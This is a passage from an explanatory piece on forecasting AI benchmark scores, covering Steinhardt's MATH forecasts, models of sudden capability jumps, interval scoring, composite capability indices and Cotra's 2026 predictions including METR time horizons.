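A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt estimated what had produced the new record of 69.6%, which OpenAI had set with a version of GPT-4.

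| Source of improvement | Expected gain in points, July 2022 | Estimated contribution by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among samples | 8, at most 25 | 0 |
| More further training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought methods | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Better-trained starting model | 4, if anyone built it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
| More text in the original training | not listed | 2 |

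The contributions add up to 18 points, less than the actual rise of 19.3. They are rough guesses, since OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4.

Steinhardt's total was nearly right, but several of its parts were wrong. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more text. He had also not considered that a new record holder could be worse than the old one in some respect, and GPT-4 had much less further training on mathematics. The 8 points came from training GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, which OpenAI had done only to get a tidy format. Steinhardt had been thinking mostly of better prompts. A better way of choosing among samples did appear and added 8.6 points, but the rules excluded it because of its training data.

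A forecast based on a list of possible gains should also include the chance that nobody delivers any of them in time. Steinhardt counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across many tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of none in a year is exp(−1.7), or 18%. For papers aimed at mathematics, he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 6%. Steinhardt doubled this to 12% because a quiet year for one is probably quiet for the other too, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

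His first combined forecast had a median of 71%. After seeing that the Metaculus community was at 74%, he raised it to 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%. The result was at his 41st percentile. Moving toward the crowd made this forecast slightly worse, but one case isn't enough to judge whether it is a good habit.

### Overlapping gains and gains that arrive together

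Adding gains in points can give absurdly high totals because improvements overlap. Once better reasoning has solved a problem, better voting can't solve it again. The highest figures for the five improvements in Steinhardt's list add up to 46 points, which would take the record from 50.3% to 96%. Converting each gain to log-odds before adding, starting from 50.3%, allows for some of the overlap and gives a total of 1.95, or a forecast of 88%. The middle figures give nearly the same forecast on either scale, 73% in points and 72% in log-odds.

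Whether the gains arrive separately matters more. Suppose each of the five has a 60% chance of appearing within the year. If they are independent, the forecast centres on about 64%, and all five are very unlikely to fail to appear. But one team may well adopt all five in a single paper, as Google did with the ingredients of Minerva. If they arrive together or not at all, the record has a 40% chance of staying at 50.3% and a 60% chance of reaching 72%. The expected gain in log-odds is the same in both cases, but the second forecast has two peaks and almost no probability near 64%.

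### A steady trend with occasional jumps

Jumps that nobody can name in advance need a rate instead of a list. Suppose that jumps arrive at random, on average λ times a year. The chance of at least one within T years is then

P(at least one jump by T) = 1 − exp(−λT).

With λ = 0.2, or one jump every five years on average, the chance is 18% after one year and 55% after four.

To turn this into a forecast, suppose a benchmark's record score is 20%. Ordinary progress raises the log-odds of that score by 0.3 a year on average, and the standard deviation of the total gain is 0.3 after one year and 0.6 after four. Each jump adds another 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so a typical jump is somewhat smaller than Minerva's.

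| Years ahead | Chance of a jump by then | Ordinary progress only | Median with jumps | 90th percentile with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 37% | 89% |
| 3 | 45% | 38% | 52% | 96% |
| 4 | 55% | 45% | 71% | 99% |

A score of 71% is at the 90th percentile of the one-year forecast and at the median of the four-year forecast, because a jump of the same size has more time to happen over four years.

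The medians rise from 27% to 71% in a smooth, slightly accelerating curve, but few individual histories in this model would look like that. In most, the record gains several points a year until a jump adds 40 or more at once. The Hypermind crowd's 2021 medians for MATH (12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%) had much the same shape, so the medians alone can't show whether the crowd expected a jump. The upper tail of the first-year forecast is more informative, and the crowd thought any score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

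The model's weak point is λ. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one improvement in fifty is ten times the usual size, which gives λ = 0.04 for a benchmark whose record rises twice a year. MATH had two jumps in less than four years, or about 0.5 a year, but that rate is probably too high for a typical benchmark, since people study MATH because it jumped.

| λ (jumps a year) | Chance within one year | Chance within four years |
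|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 86% |

One benchmark's history isn't enough to tell which row is right. If a forecaster has watched a benchmark for five years and seen one jump, the best estimate is 0.2 jumps a year, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.95. The chance of a jump within four years could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 98%. Pooling data from several benchmarks narrows the interval. Ten jumps in fifty benchmark-years give the same estimate, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.34 and a four-year chance between 35% and 74%. But the pooled interval is only valid if the benchmarks jump independently and at similar rates, which is doubtful.

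A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same event twice. If the list of improvements already includes a likely bundle, λ should cover only what the list leaves out. A higher λ makes sense for a new benchmark that few people have tried.

### What a narrow interval costs

People who expect jumps have to give wide intervals, and most years these will look needlessly vague. A proper scoring rule shows whether the width is worth it. For a 90% interval, one such rule charges the forecaster

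width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it,

so lower scores are better. Raising the upper end by one point always costs 1, and it saves 20 whenever the result is still higher. It therefore pays to keep raising it until the chance of a higher result is down to one in 20, which is the 95th percentile.

For the invented benchmark, a forecaster who expects only ordinary progress would give a one-year interval of 20% to 36%. One who uses the model with λ = 0.2 would give 20% to 83%. (Both start at 20% because a record can't fall.)

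| Result after one year | Charge for 20–36% | Charge for 20–83% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no jump) | 16 | 63 |
| 71% (jump) | 716 | 63 |
| Average, with an 18% chance of a jump | 143 | 63 |

The wide interval's penalty is 47 higher in a quiet year and 653 lower in a year with a jump, so it is the better choice if the chance of a jump is above about 7%.

Since λ is so uncertain, the size of the penalty for assuming the wrong rate matters too. If the true rate is 0.04, the narrow interval has an average penalty of 43, which is 20 lower than the wide one's. If the true rate is 0.2, the narrow interval's average penalty is 80 higher than the wide one's. A forecaster who can't decide between the two rates should therefore give the wide interval.

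This can take years to show up in a track record. With λ = 0.2 per year, there is a 45% chance of four years without a jump, and in that case the forecaster with the narrow interval would have scored better every year.

### Forecasting through a composite index

A good cross-check is to extend the trend of a composite index to the resolution date, instead of the trend in the benchmark's own scores. The item response formula then converts the index into a score. Ho and colleagues find that the best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year on their scale, where GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 2, GPT-5 should score σ(2 × (2.65 − 3)), or 33%. A year later the best model should have an ability of 3.20 and score σ(2 × (3.20 − 3)), or 60%. The method needs only enough results to estimate the difficulty and slope, so it works before the benchmark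 has a trend of its own.

The case for forecasting an aggregate score is that it is easier to predict than its parts. David Owen's 2024 study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* related BIG-Bench results to training compute. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues report that Owen found the aggregate score predictable but not the scores on individual tasks. Averaging explains much of this. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each off by about 15 points and their errors are unrelated, the forecast for the average will be off by about 3 points.

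Pimpale and colleagues tested whether an aggregate also helps to predict single benchmarks. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks, including the hardest MATH problems, and sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each forecasting method to the earlier groups and predicted the best scores in the next one. Some methods predicted a score directly from a model's release date or training computation. The others first used these to estimate a general measure of ability, then predicted the score from that measure. One measure was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Another was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers.

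| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error, starting from release date | Typical error, starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through Elo | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Predicting PC-1 first, then using it to predict the benchmark score, cut the error by a third when the forecast started from the release date. Using Elo as the intermediate measure made forecasts that started from computation much worse, so an intermediate measure doesn't always help. Some test periods were only two months long, and each included few record-setting models.

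In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings as an intermediate step to forecast scores on three harder benchmarks for January 2026. They predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for well-tuned systems, and 0.73 on RE-Bench without special tuning. The SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast 16 points too low, while the RE-Bench record reached 1.13. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was about as accurate on SWE-bench and Cybench, and far more accurate on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

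Averaging can't remove that kind of error, because a new method that helps on most benchmarks also raises the index. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated their own index from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, their forecast for the next year was slightly low. The gap becomes large over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that its index grows 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, while the highest score has grown 14 points a year since September 2024. Starting from o1-mini's 136.6, the slower pace would have given 147 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

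A single index also leaves out real differences between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid work. One dimension accounted for 79% of the variation. Zhu then hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. With linear methods, which were the most accurate, three dimensions explained about 4 percentage points more of the hidden benchmark's variance than one did. With methods based on decision trees, one dimension did better. A forecaster loses little accuracy by using one number for a typical benchmark, but should check whether the models that lead the index are also strong in the benchmark's field.

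### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra used this approach on 14 January 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median forecast for the end of December was 169. She worked out that a model at 169 should score about 85% on the main FrontierMath set, then lowered this to about 80% because progress tends to slow near the ceiling. For other unsaturated benchmarks in the index, she used the score the index implied as her median.

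The index has stayed close to that path. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, and the old trend would add about 4 more points by the end of the year. FrontierMath moved much faster. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set in June, though its index score was only 162.5. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty FrontierMath problems around that time, and a benchmark with fewer errors has a higher ceiling. But Cotra had seen a similar pattern before. A week before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, she made predictions for five benchmarks. By the end of 2025 she had overestimated progress on nearly all of them except FrontierMath, the one that jumped, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an index.

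Cotra also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five with about a 20% chance. When she reviewed them in mid-August, AI had clearly managed two of the easier five: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a simple visual novel too. AI had arguably managed only one of the harder five, writing a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and nobody had found an AI that could organise a wedding for 100 guests.

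She judged that AI was mastering the tasks 30% to 50% faster overall than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. A forecaster with only the index would have missed this unevenness. She also noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

### Updating after a jump

A new record should change the forecast for the same benchmark immediately. It is harder to predict how much further the record will rise. The table shows what several rules would have predicted for MATH in June 2023, starting from Minerva's 50.3%.

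| Rule | Forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| One more step of the size Erdil and Sevilla's model expects | 56% | −14 |
| Steinhardt's list of improvements, before he looked at Metaculus | 71% | +1 |
| Same gain in points per month as since March 2021 | 85% | +15 |
| Same gain in log-odds per month | 88% | +18 |

The forecast that treated the jump as a trend was too high by about as much as the forecast that treated it as a fluke was too low. Steinhardt also tried a compromise that assumed progress would continue at 60% of its previous pace, which again gave 71%. He chose the 60% by judgment after looking at how scores on other datasets had levelled off, so it isn't a constant that applies to other forecasts.

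The estimate of λ should also change, but only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives the initial estimate of λ = 0.2 the same weight as five years of observation with one jump. If another jump occurs in the sixth year, the estimate becomes two jumps in six years, and the chance of a jump in the following year rises from 18% to 28%. If no jump occurs in the sixth year, the chance falls to 15%.

To forecast other benchmarks, it helps to consider which causes of the MATH jump would also raise scores there. On the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, PaLM scored 58.7%, Minerva with single answers 63.9%, and Minerva with voting 75.0%. In log-odds, further training on mathematical text added 0.22 and voting added 0.53, compared with 1.66 and 0.69 on MATH. Most of the benefit of voting carried over, but little of the benefit of the training did. A forecaster would have been badly wrong to raise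 the forecast for every benchmark by the full MATH jump, or to assume that only MATH scores would rise.

A change in the pace of progress takes longer to establish. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the pace showed up in a composite index within two to three months if it affected all models and the data were only moderately noisy. But the test raises so many false alarms that a forecaster who gave a doubling a 30% chance should raise that estimate to no more than about 53% after an alarm.

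Cotra had to make this judgment within weeks of her January forecasts. She had predicted that the best model would have a METR time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, up from just under five for Claude Opus 4.5. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On the old trend, that increase would have taken about eight months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written around the start of March, Cotra raised her end-of-year guess to over 100 hours.

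The 12-hour figure alone doesn't justify such a large change, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the previous record. The interval was this wide because METR's tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra relied more on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She doubted that METR could build enough new tasks to measure time horizons accurately through the end of the year, so we may never know whether the forecast was right.
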